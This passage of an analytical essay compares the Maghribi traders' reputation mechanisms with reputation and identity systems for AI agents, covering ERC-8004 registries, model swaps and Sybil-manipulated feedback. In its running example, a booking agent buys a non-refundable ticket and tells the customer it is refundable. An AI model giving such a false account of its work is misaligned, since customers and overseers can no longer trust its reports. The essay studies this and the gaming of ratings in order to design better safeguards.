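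The percentage may understate how common the disputes were, because most of the 745 documents are letters rather than court records. Between a quarter and a half of the 12 court documents about trade concern disputes over agents. Greif's better argument is that each court document concerns one dispute, whereas an average letter probably mentions more than ten dealings through agents. Goldberg's thesis provides similar evidence. She analysed a random 15% of about 900 documents and found that discussion of legal action, including threats of it, took up just over 1% of the text.

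The historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman published 105 legal documents about partnerships, which allow a fairer comparison. About 35 concern long-distance trade, and in *The Maghribi traders* Greif finds at most three trade disputes among them. He finds 22 disputes among the other 70, which concern other commerce and industry, so disputes appear more than three times as often in those documents. All 105 are legal papers from the Geniza, so the difference is hard to attribute to which papers ended up in that storeroom.

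Edwards and Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the Geniza underrepresents lawsuits, because Muslim courts used Arabic script and the rule for depositing papers applied to Hebrew characters. Greif answers that many papers in Arabic script ended up there anyway because people did not bother to sort them, and that eleventh-century Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts. In a published set of 159 legal documents in Arabic, at least 16 concern economic ties between people of different faiths. Only one of these concerns long-distance trade, and in it a Jewish trader complains that a Muslim judge has confiscated his goods.

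Counting court cases would be a poor test even if every document had survived. A low count could mean that agents feared the court and behaved, or that the court was useless and nobody bothered to sue. Greif makes this point, but it also applies to his own theory, since merchants who could credibly threaten to shun every cheat would seldom have to. His critics accuse him of using this to excuse the lack of evidence for a coalition. He replies that it is never enough for a model to fit the behaviour, and that one must also look for evidence that people held the beliefs in question.

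### What the courts could do for a merchant

Greif therefore looks at what a trader stood to gain by suing. According to *The Maghribi traders*, Jewish courts awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. They had no independent means of compelling a man to stand trial or of checking an agent's report, and they had trouble finding agents who had moved abroad. Edwards and Ogilvie regard these courts as a public legal system because they served all Jews, not just the Maghribis. Greif stresses that traders often sat as judges in them, and Goitein thought that in business matters they were largely merchants' courts. Because a trader's judge could be a colleague, the law is hard to separate from the community.

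A case from 1085 illustrates the delays. Yahuda ibn Sighmar of Alexandria had formed a partnership with Abraham ben Faraj about ten years earlier, without a legal contract, and Abraham had sent him neither money nor accounts since. Yahuda sued only after hearing that Abraham was in Fustat. Greif sees this as evidence of the law's limited reach, but concern for his reputation evidently hadn't made Abraham pay or send accounts in those ten years either. Greif attributes this to Abraham's large profits from trade with Byzantine merchants, which made cheating worth more to him than usual.

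The partnerships that Edwards and Ogilvie emphasise also covered only part of the business. By Goldberg's count, about 75% of agency relations were unpaid formal friendships, a larger share than Goitein had estimated. Ackerman-Lieberman writes that a principal in such a friendship "would have no recourse for unsatisfactory fulfilment". *Historical Agency*, in the Jewish Review of Books, reports that merchants still widely used this form of agency in the late twelfth century, when the jurist Maimonides was compiling his code of Jewish law in Cairo. The historian Mark Cohen found that Maimonides tried to give merchants more legal options in dealing with agents. Greif takes this as a sign that merchants had not relied on courts before.

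Greif does credit the courts with making misconduct public, registering agreements, helping to define cheating and settling plain debts, where the facts were easier to prove. All four lawsuits over agents that he accepts concern money or goods that somebody failed to hand over. He suggests that traders left subtler faults, such as neglect, to reputation.

### Outsiders, gossip and Genoa

Edwards and Ogilvie cite the Maghribis' dealings with Muslims as evidence that the group was open. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif checks their references and finds six Muslim agents or partners, or ten at most. At least 550 Maghribi partners and agents are known, so this comes to between 1.1% and 1.8%. The figure is rough because it includes only the Muslims his critics cited, but Greif's own sample gave 2%.

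Greif explains the small number by the higher cost of keeping an outsider honest. But a trader who relied on the law might have made the same choice, because Muslim courts did not generally accept Jews as trustworthy witnesses. This does not explain as easily why the Maghribis also seldom employed Jews from Spain, Byzantium or Latin Europe. Greif's account explains that better, although he admits that it can be difficult to tell a Maghribi from another Arabic-speaking Jewish trader, and the relevant group may have been wider than he first thought.

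The Genoese were more open to outsiders. Between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese handled at least 18.3% of the money that Genoese merchants sent abroad through agents. In 1190–92, a third of the people in Genoa's long-distance trade were foreigners or came from nearby towns. The first figure is a share of money and the second a share of people, so neither is exactly comparable to the Maghribi percentage, but the gap is large.

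Greif also returns to his finding that far more traders acted as both merchant and agent among the Maghribis than in Genoa. He now puts the Maghribi share at 71%. But traders who exchange unpaid services necessarily act as both, so the figure is good evidence that formal friendship was common among the Maghribis but much weaker evidence about what kept the friends honest.

By Goldberg's count, about 15% of the letters' content deals with other traders' behaviour, more than any other subject except transactions. Multilateral punishment requires such news, but so does choosing an agent. In a footnote to his 2008 paper, Greif mentions that Goldberg found even less discussion of the risk that an agent might misbehave than of legal action, and much more about telling good agents from bad. Traders may therefore have used most of this news to choose agents rather than to punish them.

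For contrast, Greif cites the historian Ricardo Court's study of the Brignole family of Genoa. In thousands of letters, Court found none that gave details of a deal to anyone not already party to it. However, the letters date from the sixteenth century, about five hundred years after the Maghribi ones. For the earlier period, Greif relies mainly on his own previous work.

The evidence about Genoese courts is also indirect, because the city's court records from the twelfth and thirteenth centuries have not survived. Greif uses the books of notaries, who drew up tens of thousands of agency contracts. In one document, a witness answers questions about prices in the overseas market where another merchant's agent had worked. Wives signed their husbands' sea-loan contracts where Roman law required it, so that their property could serve as security. This would have been pointless unless somebody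 expected a court to enforce the loan. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that Genoese merchants also used informal networks. Greif agrees, but thinks that in Genoa only the victim and people close to him would punish a cheat.

### Goldberg, Ackerman-Lieberman and Bernstein

Both sides cite Goldberg, who seems to have moved away from Greif over time. Greif quotes a passage from her 2005 thesis in which merchants turn to their community, not the legal system, for much of their enforcement. In *Making Reputation Work*, Goldberg (2011) accepts much of the criticism of Greif. She still finds that the community acting as a group helped with enforcement, but in a role "rather different than that proposed by Greif". In her later book (Goldberg 2012), the traders use both personal gossip and legal mechanisms.

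The legal scholar Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, quotes stronger statements from Goldberg's 2012 work. Goldberg saw no sign that these merchants had ever expelled an established colleague, or could have done so, and she called reputation "a very minor plank" on top of a framework of markets and law. Abun's story is hard to reconcile with this, unless losing one's partners is different from being expelled. It may be different, because many people can each decide to avoid a man without anybody expelling him.

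Ackerman-Lieberman, whom the critics cite heavily, calls Greif "undoubtedly correct" that reputation mattered to a trader's future opportunities. Greif selected the quotation, and it doesn't show whether merchants acted together to shun cheats or simply preferred agents with good reputations.

In Bernstein's account, reputation works without a coalition. She studied about 200 letters available in English, along with the work of leading Geniza scholars. Merchants within each trading centre had many ties to one another. Fewer ties connected the centres, but they were enough to link any two traders in a few steps, a pattern network theorists call a small world. A merchant in Fustat would not have to follow the career of every agent in Palermo, as long as he knew somebody there who could find out about a particular agent.

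In such a network, news could reach the people who needed it even if nobody kept a membership list or had the power to exclude anyone. The critics take the traders' use of standard legal forms as a sign that they wanted to keep the option of suing, but Bernstein argues that it is also consistent with her account. She says only that private enforcement "might have" worked this way. She used only letters that happened to have been translated into English, and a map of who knew whom cannot show that a merchant refused to deal with a particular cheat.

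Bernstein also questions the wage in Greif's model. Formal friends did not pay each other, so it is unclear how a merchant could have given his agent the extra income that made honesty worthwhile. Greif told her by email that the merchant might have done it by serving his friend especially well. Bernstein replies that the friend would then owe better service in return, which would cancel the benefit. She also finds it odd that traders so seldom hired agents for a wage if a premium wage kept agents honest. Harbord's version of formal friendship avoids this problem because it needs no wage.

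### What the two sides still dispute

Edwards and Ogilvie now accept that reputation among a wider circle of traders helped to enforce contracts, and Greif says that he never doubted the Maghribis' use of courts. He also told Bernstein that the coalition could have supported trade without a complete boycott of cheats. It may therefore be unclear what the two sides still disagree about.

Greif and his critics still disagree about how much courts and reputation each contributed. Greif thinks the system rested mainly on reputation, with help from the courts, while his critics think the evidence cannot show which mattered more. The critics seem to be right that nobody can measure the two contributions. But courts are unlikely to have been the main means of controlling distant agents, because the papers on long-distance partnerships record few disputes and a formal friend had a weak legal position.

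The group's boundaries are also unclear. Greif's argument requires traders to know whose conduct other merchants will care about, although he no longer insists that all of them were Maghribis. Edwards and Ogilvie describe a network without clear boundaries, and Bernstein's account suggests that reputation could have worked in such a network. On this reading, the Maghribis are a better precedent for sharing news about agents than for doing without law.

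The claim about culture has the least direct support. Edwards and Ogilvie find no evidence that the Maghribis held more collectivist beliefs than European merchants, while Greif infers such beliefs from religious teaching and from how the traders organised their business. Testing his account properly would require finding a merchant with no stake in a quarrel who refused to hire a known cheat because he expected everybody else to refuse, and none of the five cases includes one.

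## What would an AI agent's reputation be attached to?

The Maghribi traders attached a reputation to the man who handled the money, and the same man lost business if they avoided him. The name a customer sees on an AI agent may identify neither the software that made a mistake nor the company that loses business because of it.

Suppose a travel company offers an agent that books business trips. The agent runs on an outside developer's model. The travel company wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the airlines' booking systems and gave it a memory of each customer's preferences. A customer asks for a refundable ticket, but the agent buys a non-refundable one and reports that it is refundable. The customer wants to warn others, but has to decide what the warning should be about, such as the model, the travel company or this particular agent.

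### Where the complaint could go

| Bearer of the record | What a complaint helps predict | Who loses business | How the bearer is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mistakes by any agent built on that model, on similar tasks | The developer, and operators who use the model | The operator switches to another model |
| Configured agent (instructions, tools, memory) | Mistakes on other customers' bookings | The operator | The operator edits it or relaunches it under a new name |
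| Running instance | Mistakes later in the same conversation | Almost nobody | The customer opens a new chat |
| Account or key | What its holder will do next | Whoever holds it | The holder registers again, perhaps for almost nothing |
| Operator | How carefully the company sets up its agents and handles complaints | The company's owners | The owners start a new company and find new customers |
| Developer | Roughly how good its next models will be | The developer | A large developer could hardly do it |

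Where the complaint should be attached depends on what caused the mistake. If the model misreads fare rules, other travel agents built on it will probably misread them too. If the company running the agent told it to put a low price above everything else, another company's agent may be safe on the same model. A misleading sentence on an airline's website might have confused the agent in this one conversation, in which case other customers learn little from the complaint. But if the company steers people towards non-refundable fares because they pay a higher commission, the warning should be attached to the company, even if it later changes its software.

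The most useful record for someone choosing an agent is usually that of the exact configuration and model they would use. But a record deters bad behavior only if it is hard to abandon, and a configuration is easy to abandon. The developer's name is much harder to replace, but it covers so many different agents that it is a poor guide to any one of them.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one conversation, because instructions, a malfunction or a hijacker can make one instance behave differently from the next. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's incident and maintenance history. An ID can also carry information about related instances, so one complaint can count in several places. The ID of the Lisbon conversation, for example, could link to incidents involving the same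 version of the system, all its versions, or the same user.

### Changing the model behind the name

Suppose the booking agent made 20 mistakes in its first 1,000 bookings, an error rate of 2%. The company then keeps the agent's name but moves the agent to a cheaper model that gets 10% of bookings wrong. After 50 more bookings and five more mistakes, the combined record shows an error rate of 2.4%. The new model would have to make 600 bookings before the combined rate reached 5%.

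Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, calls this kind of change drift. The protocols that agents now use to find one another let an agent advertise a skill but have no field for how often it succeeds, and its provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement. Mittal would replace this with a fuller description. An agent might advertise that it summarises a certain type of contract clause correctly about 91% of the time, on a named test of a stated size and date, using version 3.2, and that the claim is valid for thirty days. If the version changed before then, the evidence would expire immediately and the agent would need testing again.

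In the booking example, expiry would leave only the 50 new bookings, whose five mistakes give the correct error rate of 10%. But on the first day after a change, customers would have no record to judge the agent by. One compromise is to keep the old bookings at a reduced weight. If each counted as one-twentieth of a new one, the old record would amount to one mistake in 50 bookings, and the combined estimate would be 6%. That is still too low, but much closer than the 2.4% that equal weighting gives. How much weight old evidence deserves depends on how similar the two models are, which customers usually can't judge.

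Expiry also relies on somebody noticing the change. In Mittal's scheme the provider publishes the version number, so a provider that swaps models secretly can leave the number unchanged. Customers could look for a secret swap by setting tasks whose answers they already know, but small tests provide weak evidence. A batch of 20 test bookings would contain at least one mistake about 88% of the time with the new model and about 33% of the time with the old one. Mittal supports the scheme with a formal argument and a simulation in which he chose each provider's reliability, but he has not tried it on working agents.

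If an update makes old evidence expire, bad evidence expires along with good, so an operator with a poor record could release a trivial update to clear it. Keeping separate records for the model and the operator would help. Evidence that the agent misreads fares should lose weight when the model changes, but evidence that the operator refuses to compensate its customers should not, since the same people still run the company.

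Designers of identity systems disagree about whether an agent with a new model is still the same agent. Chan and colleagues would give the system a new identifier whenever the underlying model changes. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agent registries, lets the agent keep its identifier. It records each agent as a numbered token on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and internet addresses, which the owner can replace without changing the number. On an Ethereum forum, an AI developer objected that the standard leaves the language model out of the agent's identity, although the model can greatly affect the agent's behaviour. Another participant replied that services which depend on a particular model could arrange technical checks for it, and that otherwise it was fine to rely on reputation.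 But the agent may have earned its reputation with an earlier model.

A registry can also compute an agent's identifier from the contents of the agent's record. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes a directory called AGNTCY that does this. Any edit to the record changes the identifier, so users can see that they need to check again. But if the record doesn't mention the model, or the owner never updates the record, the identifier stays the same when the model changes. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further by treating the program's own code as the identity and tying it to an operator through a biometric check. This makes it much harder to swap the code secretly. If applied strictly, though, it would presumably make an agent start over without a reputation whenever its operator fixed a small bug.

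*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents manage the agents' credentials over time and have them attested again when an agent or its model changes. An agent could then keep its name while customers learned that part of the old evidence no longer applied.

### Copying an agent

A merchant who wanted a second agent as good as his first had to find another man, whereas the travel company can start another copy. As long as the copies have the same model, instructions and tools, the record of one is good evidence about the others, so a customer choosing an agent loses little if the copies share a record.

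Giving each copy of an AI agent a separate record would weaken deterrence. If a company divides its business equally among 50 copies with separate records, a complaint against one copy puts about 2% of the business at risk. With a shared record, the same complaint would put all of it at risk.

Copies can also diverge. A customer might ask the booking agent for a new answer halfway through planning a trip, then continue both versions of the conversation. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, linked to the original conversation. If the agent had stored a wrong passport number before the split, both branches would be affected, and the link would help an investigator find the second one. A mistake made in one branch after the split would not normally affect the other. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping the original ID when a customer merely saves a conversation and reopens it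 later. If an operator trained the model further on its own data, the resulting system would get a new system identifier linked to the original one.

These links are easy to break. A user can paste the text of an old conversation into a new one, and the company running the agent may not connect the two. Comparing everything a user types would catch some of these cases, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive measure may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

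A single agent can also have several unconnected identities. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, describes an agent that runs on three blockchains and has a separate token number and reputation score on each. Nothing on the blockchains proves that these belong to the same agent. The proposal would link them to one main identity. A penalty incurred on one blockchain would stay with the main identity even after the owner removed the link to that blockchain, whereas good ratings would count only while the link was active. An owner therefore couldn't remove a bad record by unlinking it, but this protection covers only identities that the owner chose to link.

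### Many agents under one developer's name

Customers who cannot tell one configured agent from another may judge them all by the developer's reputation. The economist Jean Tirole modeled this kind of shared reputation in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In his model, outsiders see a person's own record only imperfectly, so they also consider how the rest of the group has behaved. If the group has a bad reputation, outsiders will not trust even an honest member with much, so that member gains little from staying honest. People who join later inherit this distrust, so a temporary burst of cheating can do damage that lasts after those responsible have left.

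Members of a group may also neglect a reputation that they share. Suppose 100 travel companies of equal size build agents on the same model, and customers notice only the model developer's name. One company saves $500 a month by no longer checking its agent's bookings. The resulting complaints cost the 100 companies $5,000 a month in lost business, but that company loses only $50 of it. It gains $450 a month by damaging a name that the others also depend on.

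The developer has a reason to stop this, since it loses sales whenever any of the 100 operators loses customers. It can refuse to supply a careless operator, which gives it more control over the group than any single Maghribi merchant had over the other merchants. But supervising operators costs money, and a developer may tolerate a careless operator that buys a lot of its services.

The members of Tirole's group make their own choices. Agents built on the same model have more in common, because they can all share a fault that no operator introduced. The developer's name is then a fair basis for suspicion, though the model version is a better one. Customers who remember only the name may avoid a new model because of a fault the developer has already fixed, which reduces the developer's benefit from fixing it.

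### Selling an identity with its record

Under ERC-8004, the owner of an agent's token can transfer it. The software company Quicknode explains in its documentation that ratings are attached to the agent's number, not to the original owner's address, so they stay with the token when it is sold. A buyer could acquire the booking agent's 1,000 ratings, replace its registration file and run a different model under the old number. According to RNWY, which also documents the standard, a transfer clears the agent's recorded payment address, and the new owner has to verify one again. This helps prevent payments to the wrong person, but the ratings remain.

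The economist Steven Tadelis explained in *What's in a Name?* (1999) why people would pay for a name they had not earned. In his model, customers see a firm's name and record but not a change of owner. A retiring owner can therefore sell a good name to someone who wants customers' trust from the start. Tadelis found that good firms are not the only buyers of good names. An incapable newcomer may be willing to pay as much as a capable one, because it may have no other way to get a good name, whereas the capable one can earn it by working well.

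*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would therefore make the main identity non-transferable, so that nobody could buy trust that someone else had earned. But *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) gives a reason to allow sales. Suppose the owner of the booking agent plans to leave the business next month and could sell the identity for $20,000 if its record stays clean. The owner could cheat customers out of $8,000 before leaving, but their complaints would make the identity worthless. The prospect of a sale gives the owner a reason to stay honest, which a ban on sales would remove. The buyer also has a valuable name to protect, at least if it can be resold later.

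The same 2002 paper found that total welfare can fall if customers observe these sales, because the incentive depends partly on the name keeping its value when it is sold. Hiding sales seems harder to justify for AI agents, because the buyer of an agent's identity can replace all the software within minutes, whereas the buyer of a human business often keeps the staff and equipment. A registry could disclose the sale and let customers keep using any evidence that still applied, such as tests of a model that the buyer had agreed to retain.

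Even a ban would be difficult to enforce. An owner could secretly hand over the key, a secret number that controls the account, although a buyer might worry that the seller had kept a copy. An owner could also sell the company that holds the identity. Chan and colleagues note that people might also lend their IDs, but expect some reluctance because a borrower could do lasting damage to the lender's reputation.

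### Credentials and delegated authority

People need to know which agent they dealt with before they can attach a complaint to the right party. Identity systems use digital signatures for this, which let a computer check that the holder of a particular key approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) applies this to agents by extending the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. For the trip to Lisbon, the steps would be as follows.

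1. The customer signs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about her. A token here is a small file that other computers can check.

2. She registers the booking agent with the provider. Another token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.

3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others. It might let the agent spend up to $600 on flights until Friday, and it can include an address where anyone can check whether she has cancelled it.

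4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline. The airline checks the signatures, the limits and whether the delegation is still valid before it sells the ticket.

The airline now knows who authorised the purchase, but the customer with the wrong ticket wants to know who is responsible for the agent. The agent's token could name the travel company, although the scheme is mainly designed to connect an agent to its user. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term identity binding for any link between an agent and a person or company that the law recognises, and compare it to a car's licence plate. They note that existing sign-in systems authenticate users, but that nothing comparable existed for others who might take responsibility for an agent, such as an insurer.

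The link between an agent and the company responsible for it need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the company's name and release it only in a dispute, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber during a criminal investigation. Meanwhile, customers could judge the agent by its record under a lasting pseudonym. This protects privacy, but the intermediary has to know when two pseudonyms belong to the same company. Otherwise, the company can use one for honest work and another for cheating.

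It is harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake when the booking agent passes part of the job to other agents. Mittal calculates that if three agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the time, the final result is right only about 61% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. The customer sees only one name on a bad itinerary. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an ID linking each sub-agent to the agent that created it would make the mistake easier to trace.

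Cancelling a delegation token stops the agent from acting for one customer. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method called VERA that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. This is sensible, because one customer's decision should not interrupt everyone else's bookings. But cancellation is only a bilateral punishment, because Ephraim does not learn that Nissim has dismissed the agent. Ordinary access tokens would not help Ephraim either, because each works with only one service and cannot connect an agent's conduct across several.

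A valid credential also isn't evidence of good work. The agent that bought the wrong ticket could have stayed within its spending limit and presented valid signatures. Certificates of good conduct might provide that evidence, but they have failed before. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others, perhaps because the owners of sites that customers had reason to distrust wanted the certificate most.

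### The state of the standards

At the end of 2026, official standards for agent identity were still at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or last only for one task. A single-task identity may be safer for controlling access, because a thief has less time to use it. But a reputation needs to be attached to something that lasts, even if the agent uses a new credential for every task.

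*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, and in November a project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents was still being planned. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no technical standard that covered delegation from beginning to end.

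Companies have moved faster, mostly with separate systems. Singh and colleagues describe Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory through which a business can manage its own agents and their access. Payment networks want to know which agents are spending their cardholders' money. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an approved shopping agent signs its requests so that a shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. A network could also withdraw its approval of an agent, and every shop relying on that approval would then turn the agent away. This would resemble the traders' collective refusal, except that one company would decide for everybody.

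### A lasting name and an owner with something to lose

An identifier can last for decades without identifying anyone who would suffer from a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* distinguishes an agent's protocol identity, such as its token number on a blockchain, from its economic identity, the person or company that can bear the consequences. ERC-8004 provides only a protocol identity. The token shows which blockchain address controls the agent, but that address may belong to an established travel company or to someone customers can't trace.

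Many systems fall between these extremes. The central registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, requires publishers to sign in with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Singh and colleagues report that a publisher who wants a name based on an internet domain must also prove control of the domain. Either check makes it harder to impersonate an established publisher. But a new account is free and a new domain usually costs a few dollars a year, so a publisher may lose little by starting again. A registered company with no assets and few customers may also have little to lose.

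For the Lisbon ticket, the travel company is usually the best party to hold responsible. It earns the fee, chose the model, wrote the instructions, and can check the fare before the agent pays. The developer is a better choice if customers of many unrelated operators report the same mistake with the same model version. Nobody can recognise that pattern unless the operators disclose which version they were using when each mistake occurred.

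## How are AI agents' records kept, and can they be trusted?

The customer with the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon wants to warn others about the travel company's agent. Her complaint will help them only if they can find it, compare it with other reports, and have some reason to believe it.

ERC-8004 gives an AI agent's clients a public place to leave feedback. According to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, an overview for the blockchain company Alchemy, people at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025. It is still a draft, but its identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026 and are now on more than twenty networks.

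### One booking in ERC-8004

The travel company first gives its agent a number and a public file, which can list the kinds of evidence the agent supports, such as client feedback or outside checks of its work. The customer's software finds the agent, requests the ticket and pays for it. None of this passes through the registries, so they have no independent record that the booking took place.

When the customer finds out about the fare, she can leave feedback. She enters a number, adds one or two tags to show what it measures, and can link to a file with more detail, perhaps including proof of payment. She can later revoke the feedback, which marks it as revoked but doesn't delete it. Anyone can attach a response. An earlier revision of the Ethereum standard suggested that an agent might use a response to show that it had paid a refund. The Maghribi trader added the same kind of entry to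 a record when he asked his correspondent to take note of an agent's 100-dinar payment.

The registry's program rejects ratings from the agent's owner and authorised operators but accepts them from everyone else, including people who have never used the agent. Under the earlier revision, the agent had to sign a permission for each client to leave a rating, normally when it accepted the job. That would have kept strangers out, but a dishonest operator could have refused permission to difficult customers and given it to its own accounts. Ethereum conceded that requiring permission would only partly prevent false feedback.

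A third registry would handle outside checks. The travel company would submit work to a validator, which would score it from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job and compare the results, with a deposit at risk if it lied, or it might check evidence from secure hardware showing which program had run. A validator who looked up the fare would have caught the mistake. But the company would choose both the validator and the jobs to submit, so it could submit only the easy ones. Singh reports that the standard's developers withdrew this registry to rework it, and in September 2026 it was not part of the official deployment.

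Now another customer wants to know whether the agent is any good. The registry averages the ratings from whichever clients she lists, and she has to list some because there is no official score. Suppose five accounts have rated the agent. The customer with the Lisbon ticket gave it 20, and four accounts that nobody recognises each gave it 100. The average is 84 if the new customer counts all five, and 20 if she counts only the Lisbon customer, whom she knows.

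### What the registries contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the two registries on three blockchains, from their launch until 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback records, and flagged most of the reviewers as probably coordinated.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
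| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

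Most of these agents could not have done a job for a client who found them in the registry. On Ethereum, 53% had no file. An owner may reserve a number and add the file later, but few who left it out at first ever added one, and those who did usually added it within a day. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but the files were largely copies. One description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations.

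On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had empty entries, with no file. Clients might have heard of a few of them elsewhere, but it is hard to see how so many could have earned their ratings through work. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, found that agents rarely gave feedback to one another.

Registration has continued rapidly. *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025, since updated), counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by September 2026. If the proportions were the same as in May, only a small minority were agents that anyone could hire.

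### How Xiong and colleagues found coordinated reviewers

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities, which are multiple identities that one party controls and presents as independent. An account on these blockchains needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it its first coins. The researchers traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first funded it, and then to the one that funded that account. If several reviewers led back to the same source, the researchers flagged all of them. They also matched accounts across the three blockchains.

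The method ignores funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but it could still wrongly link strangers who bought their first coins on the same exchange. It would also miss somebody who funds each fake account from a different source. The percentages in the table are therefore less exact than they look.

The behaviour of the largest groups is much harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. Of the scores they gave, 73% were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again. The funding rule would probably have missed this group because the money came through a contract.

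For agents that still had feedback after the removal, the effect on scores varied by blockchain. On Ethereum, the flagged feedback had raised the median score by 11 points, and by nearly 16 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones a client is most likely to hire. On BNB Smart Chain it had lowered the median by about 9 points, and on Base it had made almost no difference. Some of the Ethereum feedback looks like paid praise, and much of the rest looks like software filling in records in bulk. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether any client lost money as a result.

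### Why the average fails

Xiong and colleagues would call an average rating a signal of trust only if it met four conditions, and the reputation registry failed all of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest raters must not be able to change the average much. Each rating must come from a real interaction with the agent, and manipulation must cost more than it earns.

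SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists some of the tags that clients can use, and their scales differ. One agent might have a quality rating of 87 out of 100, uptime of 99.77%, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of $560. These numbers have a meaningless average of about 327, which the agent could raise by responding more slowly. A reader can ask for one tag at a time, but reviewers use different scales even within a tag. On Ethereum, the median rating tagged "review" was 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, evidently because some reviewers were rating out of five and others out of 100.

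The tag may also have little to do with what the reviewer did. In Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), an agent on Base has a "successRate" of 95. The reviewer had read the agent's registration and description and confirmed that it responded, which is not enough to measure how often it succeeds. Another record on the same site has an identical account of the reviewer's work, but it is for a different agent and the score, 86, is tagged "responseTime" (Quicknode, 2026).

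A single rating can also be as large as the reviewer likes, up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating v will move the average to any target τ:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. More honest ratings would not protect the agent, because an attacker could enter a larger negative number.

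Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 prevents this, but it does not make manipulation expensive. The number of perfect ratings an attacker needs is then

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four perfect ones to reach 90. Agents typically had so few ratings that the median agent on each blockchain needed just one. A median would resist this better than an average, since an attacker would have to supply about half of all the ratings to control it.

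On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback included no evidence of a real dealing, meaning neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry does not check the proofs that reviewers supply, so anyone can make one up. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records that included a claimed payment, the same share as among records with no evidence.

Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments from reviewers. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent any payment of the kind used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services in digital dollars. Some of the other 93.8% may have been real customers who paid by card or used an agent for free, but a reader of the registry cannot tell which ones.

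The last condition is how the cost of manipulation compares with the value at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments the study could trace, the median agent had received about $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one feedback record. This ratio somewhat overstates the incentive to cheat, because a better score does not bring an attacker all of an agent's revenue. With median revenue this low, there was also little business to win or lose. A market with much more money in it would attract more skilful cheats, but it would also give clients more reason to check what they read.

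### Who should do the filtering?

People were never meant to use the plain average of ERC-8004 feedback. In the first draft, Ethereum expected most scoring to happen off the blockchain. The later revision warned that unfiltered averages were open to false feedback and added, "We expect many players to build reputation systems". SATI likewise leaves each marketplace or directory to filter, rank and weight the feedback. According to Singh, participants in the early discussion feared that a single official score would encourage monopoly and gaming.

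It is reasonable to keep raw evidence in a public database, because customers want different things and anyone can try to build a better score from it. For its own score, Quicknode (2026) counts only ratings between 0 and 100 with approved tags, then combines the result with separate scores for validation, resistance to Sybil identities and reliability. The range limit would exclude a rating of −155,000 but not a false rating of 100.

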